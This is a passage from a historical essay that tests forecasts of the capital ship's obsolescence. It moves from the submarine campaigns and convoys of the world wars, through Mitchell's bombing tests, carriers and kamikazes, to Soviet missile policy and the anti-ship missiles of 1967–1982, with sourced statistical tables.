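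These precautions required many escorts and exposed ships to other dangers. At Jutland, Britain's 37 battleships and battlecruisers needed 78 destroyers with them. Submarine alarms at Scapa Flow, the main British base in Orkney, drove the fleet west to Scotland's Atlantic coast and the north of Ireland. The new battleship *Audacious* hit a mine there on 27 October 1914 and sank. The Germans also worried about submarines, and stopped exercising in the Heligoland Bight after a British submarine sank the cruiser *Hela*.

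Submarines continued to restrict the fleets' movements. In August 1916 they sank two British light cruisers during a sweep of the North Sea. The Admiralty and Admiral John Jellicoe, who commanded the British fleet, then agreed that the fleet should normally stay north of a line from Northumberland to Denmark unless it had enough destroyers and a very good reason to cross. Submarines had done much to deny surface fleets the use of the sea, although they had not sunk any modern battleships.

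### The capital ships that submarines sank

The table counts ships sunk by submarines' torpedoes and leaves out those sunk by mines that submarines had laid.

| Type and war | Number | Age | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1914–18 | 9 | All of designs older than the *Dreadnought* type | Some alone or off a beach; others with a few escorts |
| Battleships, 1939–45 | 3 | All dated from 1913–16 | *Royal Oak* at anchor; *Barham* and *Kongō* behind destroyers |
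| Fleet carriers, 1939–45 | 8 | 6 modern, 2 converted from First World War ships | All had some destroyers with them |
| Escort carriers, 1939–45 | 8 | Nearly all new or recently converted | Most had escorts |

The first row leaves out the *Mesudiye*, an Ottoman ironclad of the 1870s. The carrier count leaves out the American *Yorktown*, which a Japanese submarine sank after aircraft had crippled her at Midway.

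In the First World War, modern battleships were hard for submarines to reach and hard to sink. In November 1916 a British submarine hit two German dreadnoughts with one salvo, but both got home. The defence looks much less secure in the Second World War. Destroyer screens let fewer submarines through but did not stop them all. In 1941 U-331 got past the destroyers screening the British battleship *Barham* and sank her, and in June 1944 two American submarines sank the large Japanese carriers *Taihō* and *Shōkaku* on the same day. Submarines sank three of the five fleet and light carriers that Britain lost, and roughly a third of those lost by all navies.

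Yet no major navy responded by giving up carriers. It needed their aircraft, and submarines could not provide them.

### The attack on trade

Submarines did far more damage to merchant ships than to warships. Merchant ships, the Jeune École's chosen target, were slower, much more numerous, and at first mostly unescorted.

Germany restrained its submarines in 1916 after American protests. By the following winter, according to *German Naval Policy, 1916‑1917*, public demand for unrestricted attacks was too strong for any government to resist. The head of the naval staff, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. The campaign began on 1 February 1917. The figures below are rounded and cover British, Allied and neutral merchant ships lost to all enemy action, mostly submarine attacks.

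| Month in 1917 | Tons lost |
|---|---|
| January | 370,000 |
| February | 540,000 |
| March | 590,000 |
| April | 880,000 |
| May | 600,000 |
| June | 690,000 |
| September | 350,000 |
| November | 290,000 |

From February to June the losses averaged about 660,000 tons a month. Holtzendorff got roughly the sinkings he had asked for, but Britain did not make peace. It rationed shipping space and grew more food, and in April the United States entered the war on its side, partly because of the submarine campaign.

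Britain also began to sail merchant ships in convoys escorted by warships. The Admiralty had resisted convoys partly because its statistics showed about 2,500 ships arriving each week, but most of these were small coastal vessels and only about 140 were ocean-going. The first trial convoy left Gibraltar in May 1917, and regular Atlantic convoys followed that summer. Ocean convoys lost less than 1% of their ships.

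Convoys worked mainly by making ships harder to find. Suppose a submarine can see a ship from ten miles away. A ship sailing alone can then be seen from anywhere in a strip 20 miles wide, so twenty ships sailing separately have strips totaling 400 miles in width. In a convoy two miles across, the same ships share a single strip 22 miles wide, so a submarine should meet them about one-eighteenth as often. When it did meet them, it usually had time for one attack before the escorts forced it to dive. The navy could therefore protect ships without destroying every submarine.

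In the Second World War, Germany placed many submarines in the path of a convoy. The first to sight it radioed headquarters, which sent the others to join a night attack on the surface. These "wolf packs" were swarms in a loose sense, coordinated by a human commander on shore. Submarine sinkings worldwide totaled about 730,000 tons in November 1942 and about 630,000 in March 1943, then fell to about 265,000 in May and under 100,000 in June. Germany lost 41 submarines in May, and Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew the packs from the main North Atlantic convoy routes.

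Long-range aircraft and small escort carriers now covered the middle of the Atlantic, where German submarines had been able to move freely on the surface. New short-wavelength radar found them at night, and the submarines' receivers could not detect it. The radio messages that coordinated the packs also revealed their positions, because escorts could locate the transmitters and codebreakers could often read the messages. With more escorts, some could stay behind to hunt a submarine while others guarded the convoy. American shipyards were also building merchant ships faster than Germany could sink them.

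The Allies had the resources to defend their shipping against submarines, but Japan did not, and it was slow to organize convoys. American submarines sank nearly five million tons of Japanese merchant shipping, more than half of Japan's total merchant losses, while the United States lost 52 submarines. Japan depended on imported oil and food, and it was running out of both before it surrendered.

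### How far Scott was right

Scott's prediction, taken literally, was wrong. Fleets fought at Jutland, and large armies landed at Gallipoli, in Normandy and across the Pacific, all within reach of submarines. The British battle fleet gave up blockading German ports at close range but helped to cut off most of Germany's overseas trade from a distance. *Navies of the Future* reports that in October 1919 Fisher was still predicting that only submersible warships would be usable in future wars, but navies used surface warships in the Second World War too.

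Battle fleets survived, but only by keeping out of some waters and taking many destroyers into others, so Scott's critics were only partly right. Scott was arguably half right about fleets and badly wrong about trade, where he had seen the least danger. Submarines won no war on their own, but they came closest to doing so by attacking the merchant ships that capital ships were supposed to protect. The closing of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 showed that trade is still the easier target.

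Submarines also became expensive. In 1914 a British battleship cost roughly as much as twenty submarines. Submarines had to grow to dive deeper, travel farther and stay under longer, much as torpedo boats had grown into destroyers. A new American attack submarine costs more than $4 billion, well above the price of a destroyer, and the *Ohio*-class missile submarines displace about as much as the *Dreadnought* did.

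## Aircraft and the end of the battleship, 1919 to 1945

Navies kept building battleships even after torpedo boats and submarines made them harder to protect. Aircraft ended the battleship's time as the capital ship, and by 1945 the aircraft carrier had replaced it. The prediction that aircraft would make battleships obsolete came true, so any rule for judging similar forecasts has to account for it.

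Its best-known advocate was Brigadier General William "Billy" Mitchell, who had led American air units in France in 1918 and wanted an air force independent of the Army and Navy. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he told a Senate subcommittee in August 1919 that air warfare could develop so far "as to almost make navies useless on the surface of the waters". He also said that a thousand bombers would cost about as much as one battleship. A generation earlier, Clowes had counted only thirty torpedo boats to a battleship. Mitchell's comparison left out the cost of airfields and assumed that the bombers could find and hit a ship at sea.

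Mitchell wanted the Army's airmen to take over coastal defence from the Navy. Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008) notes that this role brought a large share of a shrinking defence budget, so both services had money at stake.

### The *Ostfriesland* test

In late 1920 the Navy tested bombs on the old battleship *Indiana*. It dropped dummy bombs to find where real ones would land, then set off explosives at those points. Captain William Leahy reported that bombs were unlikely to destroy a modern battleship or put it completely out of action. Photographs of the damage reached the newspapers, and Congress pressed for a fuller trial. The Navy then invited the Army to help bomb several German warships the United States had received after the war. The largest was the *Ostfriesland*, a dreadnought that had fought at Jutland.

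Mitchell wanted to find out whether bombers could sink a battleship, while the Navy wanted to compare types of bomb, so it planned to start with small ones and send inspectors aboard between attacks. The rules allowed the Army two direct hits with its 2,000-pound bombs, the heaviest it had, and banned torpedoes. The ship would lie at anchor about 70 miles from the Army's airfield, with no crew to fire guns or pump out water.

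Air Force Magazine argues that the Navy made the test as difficult as it could for Mitchell, since the long flight left his bombers little time over the target. Captain Alfred Johnson, the naval officer who directed the air attacks, disagreed in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*. He explained that the site Mitchell had suggested, off Cape Hatteras, would have required a new air base and that the water there was too deep for anchoring. The conditions were still far easier than those of war, because the weather was good, a line of destroyers marked the route, and the aircraft bombed from 2,000 feet or less.

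The table gives the count from Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*.

| Date | Weight of bomb | Dropped | Direct hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 1921 | 250 pounds | 33 | 8 |
| 20 July | 550 pounds | 8 | 4 |
| 20 July | 600 pounds | 11 | 1 |
| 21 July | 1,000 pounds | 5 | 3 |
| 21 July | 2,000 pounds | 7 | 0 |

The sixteen direct hits did little serious harm, and none of the bombs got through the armoured deck. A bomb dropped from 4,000 feet reaches only about 500 feet per second, less than half the speed it could gain from a much greater height. The near misses did more damage because a bomb that explodes underwater beside a ship can crush the hull, while one that explodes on an open deck loses most of its force to the air. By the second morning the *Ostfriesland* was leaking, listing five degrees and sitting three feet lower at the stern.

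Mitchell and Johnson had discussed a practice bomb that damaged a nearby minesweeper without hitting it, and agreed that near misses would probably do the most harm. Mitchell's crews had orders to drop their 2,000-pound bombs close alongside the ship, where they would not count toward the two-hit limit that would end the attack. Johnson told them to bring only three of these bombs, but Mitchell sent more. The first fell at 12:18 p.m. The ship rolled over and sank at 12:40, and the last bomber dropped its bomb where she had been.

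### How the services read the result

The Joint Army and Navy Board, which advised both services, concluded in August that aircraft had made battleships' work more dangerous but had not made them obsolete. The board also warned that darkness, fog and bad weather would make it much harder for aircraft to find ships, according to a newspaper of the time recounted in JFK+50's *Bombing Tests Prove Projectiles Superior* (2021). In his own report, which soon reached the press, Mitchell claimed that if the Army had been free to attack as it wished, none of the ships would have stayed serviceable for ten minutes.

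Sceptics have mostly pointed out that the ship had no crew aboard. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019) argues that a competent crew could easily have contained the first day's flooding and would probably have saved the ship in the second attack too. The Navy later ran a similar test on the unfinished battleship *Washington*. Time reported in 1925 that the Navy had set off three of the largest bombs and two of the largest torpedo charges underwater against her hull. She stayed afloat for four days with nobody pumping or making repairs, until a battleship's guns sank her.

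The *Washington* had much better underwater protection than the *Ostfriesland*, so sceptics could fairly argue that Mitchell had sunk a ship of an old design. But a navy at war has to use old ships as well as new ones, and bombs could get heavier. In November 1944 British bombers used 12,000-pound bombs to sink the modern German battleship *Tirpitz*, which was also at anchor, in a Norwegian fjord.

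### Hitting a moving ship

Three weeks before the *Ostfriesland* sank, naval aircraft attacked the old American battleship *Iowa* while she steamed under radio control. They found her without trouble, dropped 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet and hit her twice. Johnson defended the crews by calculating that fifteen of the bombs would have hit a ship the size of the *Ostfriesland*. But the *Iowa* was making only six knots, according to Naval Gazing, and nobody was shooting at the aircraft. In similar British trials against the *Agamemnon*, all 114 bombs missed.

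A bomb takes about 28 seconds to fall from 12,000 feet, and a ship steaming at 21 knots moves almost 1,000 feet in that time. If the captain turns when he sees the bombs leave the aircraft, the bomber's crew has aimed at the wrong place. A bomber can fly lower to shorten the fall, but then it is easier to shoot down and its bombs hit at a lower speed.

Dive bombers partly solved this problem by shortening the bomb's fall. A bomb released at 1,500 feet in a steep dive at about 240 knots falls for only about three and a half seconds. A ship at 30 knots moves about 175 feet in that time, much less than the length of a battleship. Torpedo aircraft avoided the problem by flying low and aiming ahead of the ship, and their torpedoes also opened the hull below the waterline.

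The table compares attacks on ships under way. The wartime figures are approximate, and the aircraft counts include some planes that never released their weapons.

| Target | Method | Bombs, torpedoes or aircraft | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Iowa*, 1921 trial | Level bombing | 80 bombs | 2 |
| *Agamemnon*, British trials | Level bombing | 114 bombs | 0 |
| *Arkansas*, 1922 practice | Torpedo | 17 torpedoes | 8 |
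| *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*, 1941 | Level bombing | 34 aircraft | 2 |
| *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*, 1941 | Torpedo | 49 torpedoes | 8 to 11 |
| Japanese fleet at Midway, 1942 | Level bombing by B-17s | 300 bombs | 0 |
| Japanese carriers at Midway, 1942 | Torpedo | 41 aircraft | 0 |
| Japanese carriers at Midway, morning of 4 June 1942 | Dive bombing | Fewer than 50 aircraft | At least 8 |

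The torpedo figures vary most. HistoryCentral's chronology describes the *Arkansas* as manoeuvring at full speed with two other battleships, but she was not firing back, so the pilots attacking her did not have to survive defensive fire before they could aim. At Midway, slow American torpedo planes attacked with little fighter protection, and the Japanese shot nearly all of them down. American dive bombers arrived while the defending fighters were out of position and set three carriers on fire within minutes.

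Level bombing, the method Mitchell's crews had practised, was consistently the least effective form of air attack against moving ships. The best-known exception came in September 1943, when German aircraft sank the Italian battleship *Roma* at sea from high altitude, but they used radio-guided bombs. Mitchell had asked for a torpedo attack in the 1921 tests, but the Navy refused, so the tests left out the weapon that later did its battleships the most harm.

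### From Taranto to Malaya

Twenty-one biplanes from the British carrier *Illustrious* attacked the Italian fleet in its harbour at Taranto on the night of 11 November 1940. Eleven carried torpedoes, five of which hit. The British lost two aircraft and put three of Italy's six battleships out of action, one of them for the rest of the war.

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 with about 350 aircraft from six carriers. The aircraft sank four of the eight American battleships there and damaged the other four. Japan lost 29 aircraft. Level bombers dropped 49 armour-piercing bombs on the moored ships and scored about ten hits, one of which blew up the *Arizona*. This was a far higher hit rate than level bombers usually achieved against ships at sea. The harbour was shallow enough for salvage, and six of the eight battleships returned to service.

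Mitchell predicted in 1924 that a war with Japan would begin with an early-morning air attack on Pearl Harbor. He was only partly right, because he expected the attackers to fly from captured islands rather than carriers, though Station HYPO, a naval history site, presents the prediction as having come true. He had asked for two carriers of his own in 1919, but by 1924 he doubted that carriers could put enough aircraft into the air at once.

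Three days after Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft sank the new British battleship *Prince of Wales* and the older battlecruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. Aircraft had never before sunk a capital ship that was under way and defending itself on the open sea. Until then, defenders of the battleship could still say that both fleets attacked earlier had been surprised in harbour, as the Russians had been at Port Arthur. The two British ships were sailing with four destroyers, moving fast and firing at the 85 aircraft that attacked them. The *Repulse* dodged the first torpedoes, but then aircraft came at her from several directions at once, and any turn exposed her to some of them. The British lost 840 men, and the Japanese lost three aircraft.

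The Hoover Institution essay on the carrier air wing attributes the end of the battleship to the torpedo, but only once aircraft carried it. Speed was a large part of the aircraft's advantage. An aircraft flying at 150 knots closed from 1,500 metres to 400 in about 14 seconds, while a 20-knot torpedo boat took more than seven times as long. Aircraft could also set out from hundreds of miles away, in weather that would have exhausted a torpedo boat's crew.

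The attack off Malaya fits Mitchell's forecast better than the carrier battles do, because the attackers were large land-based bombers. But the British ships had no fighters overhead. Johnson had argued in 1921 that slow, heavy bombers could not survive against light fighters, and that ships with their own fighters would therefore be safe. He was too optimistic, but navies did adopt fighter cover as the remedy. A battleship that needed fighters wherever it went had to travel with a carrier, whose other aircraft could attack enemy ships long before they came within range of the battleship's guns.

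### Why the carrier took over

A battleship could hit targets about 20 miles away, while a carrier's aircraft could attack at 200 miles and so cover about a hundred times the area. In the Coral Sea in May 1942, American and Japanese fleets fought for two days without their ships ever seeing each other. A battleship could contribute anti-aircraft fire to a battle like that, but it could not attack the enemy's fleet.

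Carriers replaced battleships even though they were no harder to sink. They carried fuel and bombs beneath thinly protected decks, and one or two hits could stop them from operating aircraft. In 1942 the United States lost four of its large carriers and none of its modern battleships. Japan lost four large carriers at Midway alone. Vulnerability alone therefore does not make a ship obsolete, or navies should have given up the carrier before the battleship.

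By the end of the war, the United States had commissioned 17 *Essex*-class carriers and cancelled five planned battleships that would have been its largest. A single *Essex* cost somewhat less than the newest battleships, but it also needed about 90 aircraft, a steady supply of new planes and trained pilots, and a screen of escorts, which made the whole system more expensive. Later carriers were much bigger, and by 1955 the American *Forrestal* displaced more than any battleship ever built.

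The bomber, which Mitchell had said cost a thousandth as much as a battleship, helped to retire the battleship, but another large and costly ship, the aircraft carrier, replaced it. 19FortyFive's *The Navy's Biggest Fear* says that aircraft outranged naval guns and took over the battleship's mission. It adds that a carrier can be kept up to date by changing its aircraft, while a battleship's power was built into the ship.

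The battleship is the case that satisfied premise 5, that something else takes over the ship's job. The other four premises were also at least partly true, but navies accepted the danger until they had something better to build.

Navies also adopted the carrier partly by accident. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships and barred the United States from finishing the battlecruisers it was building. The U.S. Navy converted two of them into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which gave the fleet years of practice with large carriers before the war. Even so, the Navy's General Board insisted in 1925 that the battleship was the "element of ultimate force in the fleet", and the United States finished ten new battleships between 1941 and 1944.

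### What battleships still did

Most of those ten were useful, because aircraft could not do everything. Few pilots could find and attack a ship at night. In November 1942, off Guadalcanal, the American battleship *Washington* wrecked the Japanese battleship *Kirishima* with radar-directed gunfire around midnight. In December 1943 the British battleship *Duke of York* caught the German *Scharnhorst* in the Arctic darkness, and destroyers helped sink her with torpedoes. The Joint Board had been right about darkness and weather, which continued to limit aircraft for a long time. The Hoover Institution essay dates the battleship's undeniable end to about twenty years after Pearl Harbor, when the United States finished equipping its carriers with all-weather aircraft.

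Battleships also sank carriers that came within range. In June 1940 the *Scharnhorst* and her sister ship *Gneisenau* surprised the British carrier *Glorious* off Norway while she had no aircraft in the air, and sank her with gunfire. Even sinking the *Bismarck* in 1941 took both kinds of ship. A torpedo from a carrier's aircraft jammed her rudder, and British battleships then caught up with her and wrecked her with their guns.

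By 1944, though, American battleships mainly supported other ships and troops. They bombarded beaches before landings, and in July 1945 they shelled targets around Hitachi, north-east of Tokyo, according to an account quoted by JF Ptak Science Books (2014). They also sailed in the ring of escorts around the carriers that had displaced them, and were among the carriers' best defences. The U.S. Navy's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* (1945) credits a typical battleship with 165 anti-aircraft barrels at the end of the war, compared with 42 for a destroyer.

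### The kamikaze campaign

In October 1944, as American forces landed in the Philippines, Japanese pilots began deliberately crashing their aircraft into ships. Conventional attacks had become nearly hopeless against American fighters and guns. A kamikaze was in effect a cheap guided weapon, steered by a pilot who could pick a target and follow it as it turned. Japan could use obsolete aircraft and poorly trained pilots for these attacks.

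The *Antiaircraft Action Summary* counts 999 aircraft that definitely tried to crash into ships. Of these, 314 (31%) hit, 160 missed but did damage, and 525 did no damage. They sank 46 ships. Other lists differ, partly because their compilers made mistakes. Kamikaze Images, a site that checks such lists, found one that included the same landing ship twice under different dates.

The hit rate of suicide aircraft depends on which aircraft are counted. The Navy estimated that 1,100 took off on suicide missions between February and May 1945. Fighters shot down or turned back about 500, ships' guns stopped 420, and 180 hit ships. Those 180 were 30% of the aircraft that came within range of the guns, but 16% of those that took off. The US Strategic Bombing Survey later counted 2,550 suicide sorties up to the end of the Okinawa campaign, of which 475, or 19%, hit a ship or crashed close enough to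 damage one.

Kamikazes were far more effective than conventional air attacks. The U.S. Navy's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary* (1945) found that between October 1944 and April 1945 it took 3.6 suicide aircraft to score a hit, compared with 37 conventional ones. Japan also lost fewer aircraft per hit in suicide attacks, 3.6 against 6.1, because conventional attackers lost many aircraft and scored few hits. Kamikazes flew only in the last ten months of the war, but they caused 64% of all cases in which enemy aircraft sank or damaged an American naval ship.

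Part of the reason was psychological, since heavy gunfire normally made many pilots drop their bombs early or turn away. The Navy's headquarters observed in April 1945, in a passage quoted by the Naval History and Heritage Command, that gunfire did not deter a pilot who meant to die. The guns had to destroy his aircraft or damage it too badly for him to steer.

### Which ships they hit

The table covers February to May 1945, which includes the battle of Iwo Jima and most of the Okinawa campaign. Its figures come from ships' reports, which were incomplete for April and May.

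| Type of ship | Attacks | Hits | Damaging near misses | Sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and cruisers | 35 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Large fleet carriers | 38 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Light and escort carriers | 16 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Destroyers and destroyer escorts | 235 | 78 | 29 | 7 |
| Other naval and merchant ships | 187 | 64 | 27 | 11 |

Over the whole campaign, kamikazes sank three escort carriers, which were small and slow, but no large fleet carrier, battleship or cruiser. A crashing aircraft usually did its damage above the waterline, so a big ship could burn badly and stay afloat. The attacks could still achieve a mission kill, which puts a ship out of action without sinking it and so doesn't appear in a count of sunken ships. On 11 May 1945 two kamikazes hit the carrier *Bunker Hill* within a minute and killed nearly 400 men. The ship reached home but never fought again. Three days later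 another kamikaze put the *Enterprise* out of the war.

Japanese pilots had instructions to prioritize carriers and troop transports, but they attacked destroyers far more often. The destroyers were stationed farther out, and many pilots attacked the first ships they met.

### Turning and shooting

Navy analysts studied 474 attacks to find out how a captain should respond to one. About 36% of the attackers hit a ship. Battleships, cruisers and carriers did better when they turned sharply, since their size kept their guns steady. Destroyers did worse, because a small ship rolls in a hard turn and throws off its gunners' aim. Destroyers that turned may also have lost the protection of other ships' guns by moving out of their range.

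The best direction for a ship to turn depended on how the aircraft approached. Pilots made larger errors along their line of flight than to either side, so a ship facing a steep dive did best to lie across the aircraft's path, where a pilot who came in slightly long or short would miss its narrow width. An aircraft flying just above the water would run into the side of a ship in that position, so against a low attack the ship did better to turn its bow or stern towards the attacker and offer a narrower target. Attackers hit 29% of the time when ships followed this advice and 47% when they did not. The analysts called the conclusions preliminary, and some of the categories they were based on had ten cases or fewer.

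Gunfire improved more clearly. The most important new device was the proximity fuze, a tiny radio in the shell that detonated it near an aircraft. The Navy judged it about three times as effective as a timed fuze. Between February and April 1945, 86% of the suicide aircraft that attacked the fast carrier force missed, up from 52% in the Philippines. The force had practised more and was firing earlier, but it had also faced few large coordinated attacks.

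Ships on their own were much easier to overwhelm, because a handful of aircraft could saturate their defences. The Navy concluded that one destroyer could not be expected to defend itself against more than one attacking aircraft at a time. If two attacked together, the crew had to divide its guns or let one come closer while firing at the other. On 11 May four aircraft hit the destroyer *Evans*.

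### Pickets, fighters and airfields

At Okinawa the Navy set up 15 radar picket stations, many of them 40 to 60 miles from the transports they protected. Destroyers at these stations warned of raids and directed fighters towards the attackers. This greatly reduced the number of surprise attacks, but the destroyers suffered heavy losses. On 4 May, the destroyer *Morrison* and a rocket-armed landing ship sank at one station, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-046-2*.

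The carrier force, by contrast, usually assigned picket duty to a whole division or squadron of destroyers that had trained together. These pickets' guns and the fighters they directed destroyed 113 aircraft during the Okinawa campaign. Two of the destroyers were damaged and none sank. Cheap attackers could beat an isolated ship, so the remedy was to station several expensive ships together.

The distance at which defending fighters met a raid mattered even more than the number of fighters. When they met one, they usually shot down about 60% of it and scattered the rest. If there were four attackers to each fighter and they met ten miles from the carriers, half the attackers still reached the ships. At 50 miles only 2% did, because the scattered pilots could rarely find the fleet alone. Detection was the weak point, since more than half of the aircraft that reached the carriers were in groups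 that no fighter had intercepted. Clouds had probably hidden most of them.

The Navy raised the number of fighters on a typical large carrier from fewer than 40 to about 73 and removed bombers to make room. The kamikazes therefore reduced the carriers' striking power even when they hit nothing. American aircraft also attacked the kamikazes' airfields. For several weeks in April and May 1945, B-29 heavy bombers spent about three-quarters of their effort on airfields instead of Japanese cities and factories.

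These measures allowed the fleet to stay off Okinawa until the island fell, though more than 4,900 sailors were killed by all causes. The attacks also declined, from 354 attempted crashes in April to 40 in June. Japan had lost many pilots, and it was also saving aircraft for the expected invasion of its home islands. The Navy believed that 8,000 to 9,000 aircraft remained. At the hit rate of February to May, 8,000 sorties would have produced about 1,300 hits, and the Navy expected the pilots to aim for crowded troopships.

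Some of those aircraft would have been primitive. On the night of 29 July, a few wood-and-fabric biplane trainers attacked a group of American destroyers in bright moonlight. They flew at no more than 90 knots, and no ship's radar picked them up until they were 13 miles away. They sank the *Callaghan* and damaged another destroyer. Tests on a similar wooden aircraft suggested that a proximity fuze would work reliably only within about 30 feet, instead of the 100 feet expected against an ordinary warplane. The Navy thought the trainers' slowness and fragility would make up for this, but Japan surrendered before the Navy had to test that belief.

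## Anti-ship missiles, 1950s to 1991

An anti-ship missile does roughly what a kamikaze did, without a pilot. The first ones in wide use looked like small aircraft. An autopilot held the missile on course after launch, then a radar in the nose homed in on the ship's echo for the last few miles.

Missiles also allowed small boats to carry heavy weapons. A gun that fires a one-ton shell recoils so hard that only a very big ship can carry it, while a missile propels itself and puts little strain on its launcher. The Soviet Styx had a warhead of nearly half a ton and a range of about 46 kilometres (25 nautical miles), and a boat of less than 100 tons could carry two. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the maximum range of his navy's best guns as 40 kilometres. A missile boat could attack a battleship from beyond the range of its guns, whereas the torpedo boats of the 1880s had to get within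 a few hundred metres.

### Khrushchev and the big ships

Khrushchev inherited a large programme of cruisers and destroyers from Stalin, who died in 1953. Khrushchev's memoirs (1974) describe a film in which an aircraft sank a ship on the Black Sea with the first missile it fired. When he visited the Pacific fleet in 1954, he watched torpedo boats attack from very close range and miss with every torpedo. The fleet's gunnery exercises struck him as old-fashioned.

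A year or so later Admiral Nikolai Kuznetsov, the head of the navy, asked for many more cruisers and destroyers. Khrushchev asked whether the navy could withstand the British and Americans if it had all of them. Kuznetsov said it would still be far inferior, and the leadership shelved the plan. France had reasoned in much the same way about Britain in the 1880s. Khrushchev dismissed Kuznetsov and put the money into missiles, aircraft and submarines.

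According to Time's *Russia*, Khrushchev thought missiles had made surface ships "sitting ducks" and scrapped four unfinished cruisers. The CIA's *Soviet Navy Intelligence and Analysis During the Cold War* says construction of major surface warships almost stopped. In January 1960 Khrushchev told the Soviet parliament that surface fleets would soon be obsolete. According to Navypedia, the Kynda class of missile cruisers was his one concession to the admirals who wanted big ships. The navy got only four of the sixteen Kyndas it had planned.

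In his memoirs, Khrushchev viewed carriers more favourably than cruisers. He ranked the carrier second only to the submarine and admitted to "a nagging desire" for some, but the Soviet Union could not afford them. He dictated this after losing power, and hindsight may have influenced his account. Still, he mentions cost throughout, and his forecast seems to have been partly a judgement about missiles and partly a way to save money.

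He also describes a map exercise at Sevastopol in which an officer reported that the Soviet fleet had routed its enemy and was entering the Mediterranean. Khrushchev objected that enemy missiles would already have sunk it. The officer replied that he had never heard of aircraft that launched missiles. The Soviet Union had such aircraft but had kept them secret from its own naval commanders.

Khrushchev lost power in October 1964. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, whom he had appointed to replace Kuznetsov, spent the next two decades building the kind of fleet Khrushchev had rejected. In 1967 Gorshkov publicly criticized the influential "authorities" who had thought atomic weapons made navies worthless. A Soviet paper released in translation by the CIA (1973) argued that the navy needed a strong surface fleet for many of its missions, even in peacetime. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports that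 argument, since the Soviet navy played relatively little part in it, according to the CIA's history.

By the time Gorshkov retired in 1985, the Soviet Union had four 36,000-ton aircraft carriers and the world's largest nuclear-powered cruisers in service or under construction. Its first carrier with a large flight deck, shown in the artwork of the U.S. Navy's *Understanding Soviet Naval Developments* (1992), was named after Kuznetsov.

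The return to big ships does not prove that they could have survived a war, because they never fought one. Politics may help explain the return, since Gorshkov was a skilled bureaucrat and Khrushchev's successors were more willing to take military advice. But submarines and land-based missiles had also left some jobs undone, especially showing the flag abroad and controlling the waters near home. Khrushchev had dealt with premise 5, that the ship's job can be dropped or done by something else, mostly by declaring that a socialist country did not need to land troops overseas.

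### The *Eilat* and the missile boats of 1973

In October 1967 Egyptian missile boats fired four Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* off Port Said. Three hit, sinking her and killing 47 of her crew of about 250. She was the first warship sunk by missiles fired from another vessel. *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994) reports that Israeli intelligence knew about the missiles at Port Said but had not told the *Eilat*'s captain. Her crew never fired their guns at the missiles or the boats.

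Israel was replacing its destroyers with small missile boats from France, armed with the Israeli Gabriel missile. The Styx had about twice the Gabriel's range. The Jerusalem Post's *Navy* says an Israeli boat would be under threat for 20 to 30 minutes before it could get close enough to fire back.

Herut Tsemach, the Israeli navy's chief electronics officer, had no Styx missile to examine, so he tried to imagine what his counterpart in Leningrad had put in it. He proposed equipment that would measure the wavelength and pulse rate of the missile's radar and send back similar signals to drown out the real echo or create false ones. As a backup, rockets would scatter chaff, strips of aluminium that reflect radar. Mosaic's *How Israel Spirited Five Boats Out of France and Transformed Naval Warfare* (2020) notes that only combat could show whether he had guessed right. The whole flotilla exercised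 together for the first time in the first week of October 1973 and returned to base the day before war broke out.

The first battle took place off the Syrian port of Latakia on the first night of the war. The Syrians fired first and missed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Weapon Systems* (1976) puts the first Gabriel launch at 11:35 p.m. and lists five Syrian vessels sunk, including three missile boats. The table gives Schulte's figures for the war and leaves out four Gabriel hits on merchant ships, which Syrian boats were using as cover.

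| Engagement, October 1973 | Styx fired | Styx hits | Gabriels fired | Gabriel hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latakia, 6 October | 8 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Baltim, 8 October | 16 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Latakia, 10 October | 12 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Tartus, 11 October | 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Other incidents | 8 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 0 | 50 | 19 |

The Styx missile went from three hits in four shots to none in 47. Luck is very unlikely to explain the change, because even a missile with only a 6% chance of hitting would miss 47 times in a row only about one time in twenty.

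Jamming and chaff probably do not fully explain why the Styx failed against Israeli missile boats. The Styx's designers had not intended it for small, agile targets, and the boats were roughly a tenth the size of the *Eilat*, which displaced 2,555 tons. In 1970 Egypt had fired four at an Israeli fishing boat, and all four missed, although a near miss sank it. The Israeli missile boats also manoeuvred at high speed, and in three cases gunners shot down incoming missiles with small arms or machine guns. The Styx could still do great damage to an unprepared enemy. India fired nine at Karachi in 1971, and eight hit ships or shore targets, sinking a Pakistani destroyer and a minesweeper.

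Israel's success is good evidence against premise 4, that the defender cannot adapt at a bearable cost. Israel defeated the missile six years after losing a destroyer to it. But this isn't evidence for big ships, because the equipment fitted on small boats, which had replaced the destroyers.

### The Falklands and the *Stark*

Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, and Britain sent a fleet with two aircraft carriers to retake them. On 4 May two Argentine aircraft each fired a French-made Exocet missile at the British ships. One hit the destroyer *Sheffield*, which was serving as a radar picket, a job in which many destroyers had been lost at Okinawa. In Schulte's account the warhead did not explode, but the missile's unburned fuel started fires that the crew could not control. Twenty men died, and the ship was lost.

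A Guardian article about the declassified inquiry, preserved by News Sniffer, reports that the *Sheffield* was "not fully prepared". The officer in charge of air defence was having coffee in the wardroom, his assistant had also left the operations room, and the radar that could have detected the aircraft was blanked out. According to the UK Defence Journal's *Peace and the Royal Navy*, the board of inquiry thought that quick and correct reactions might have frustrated the attack.

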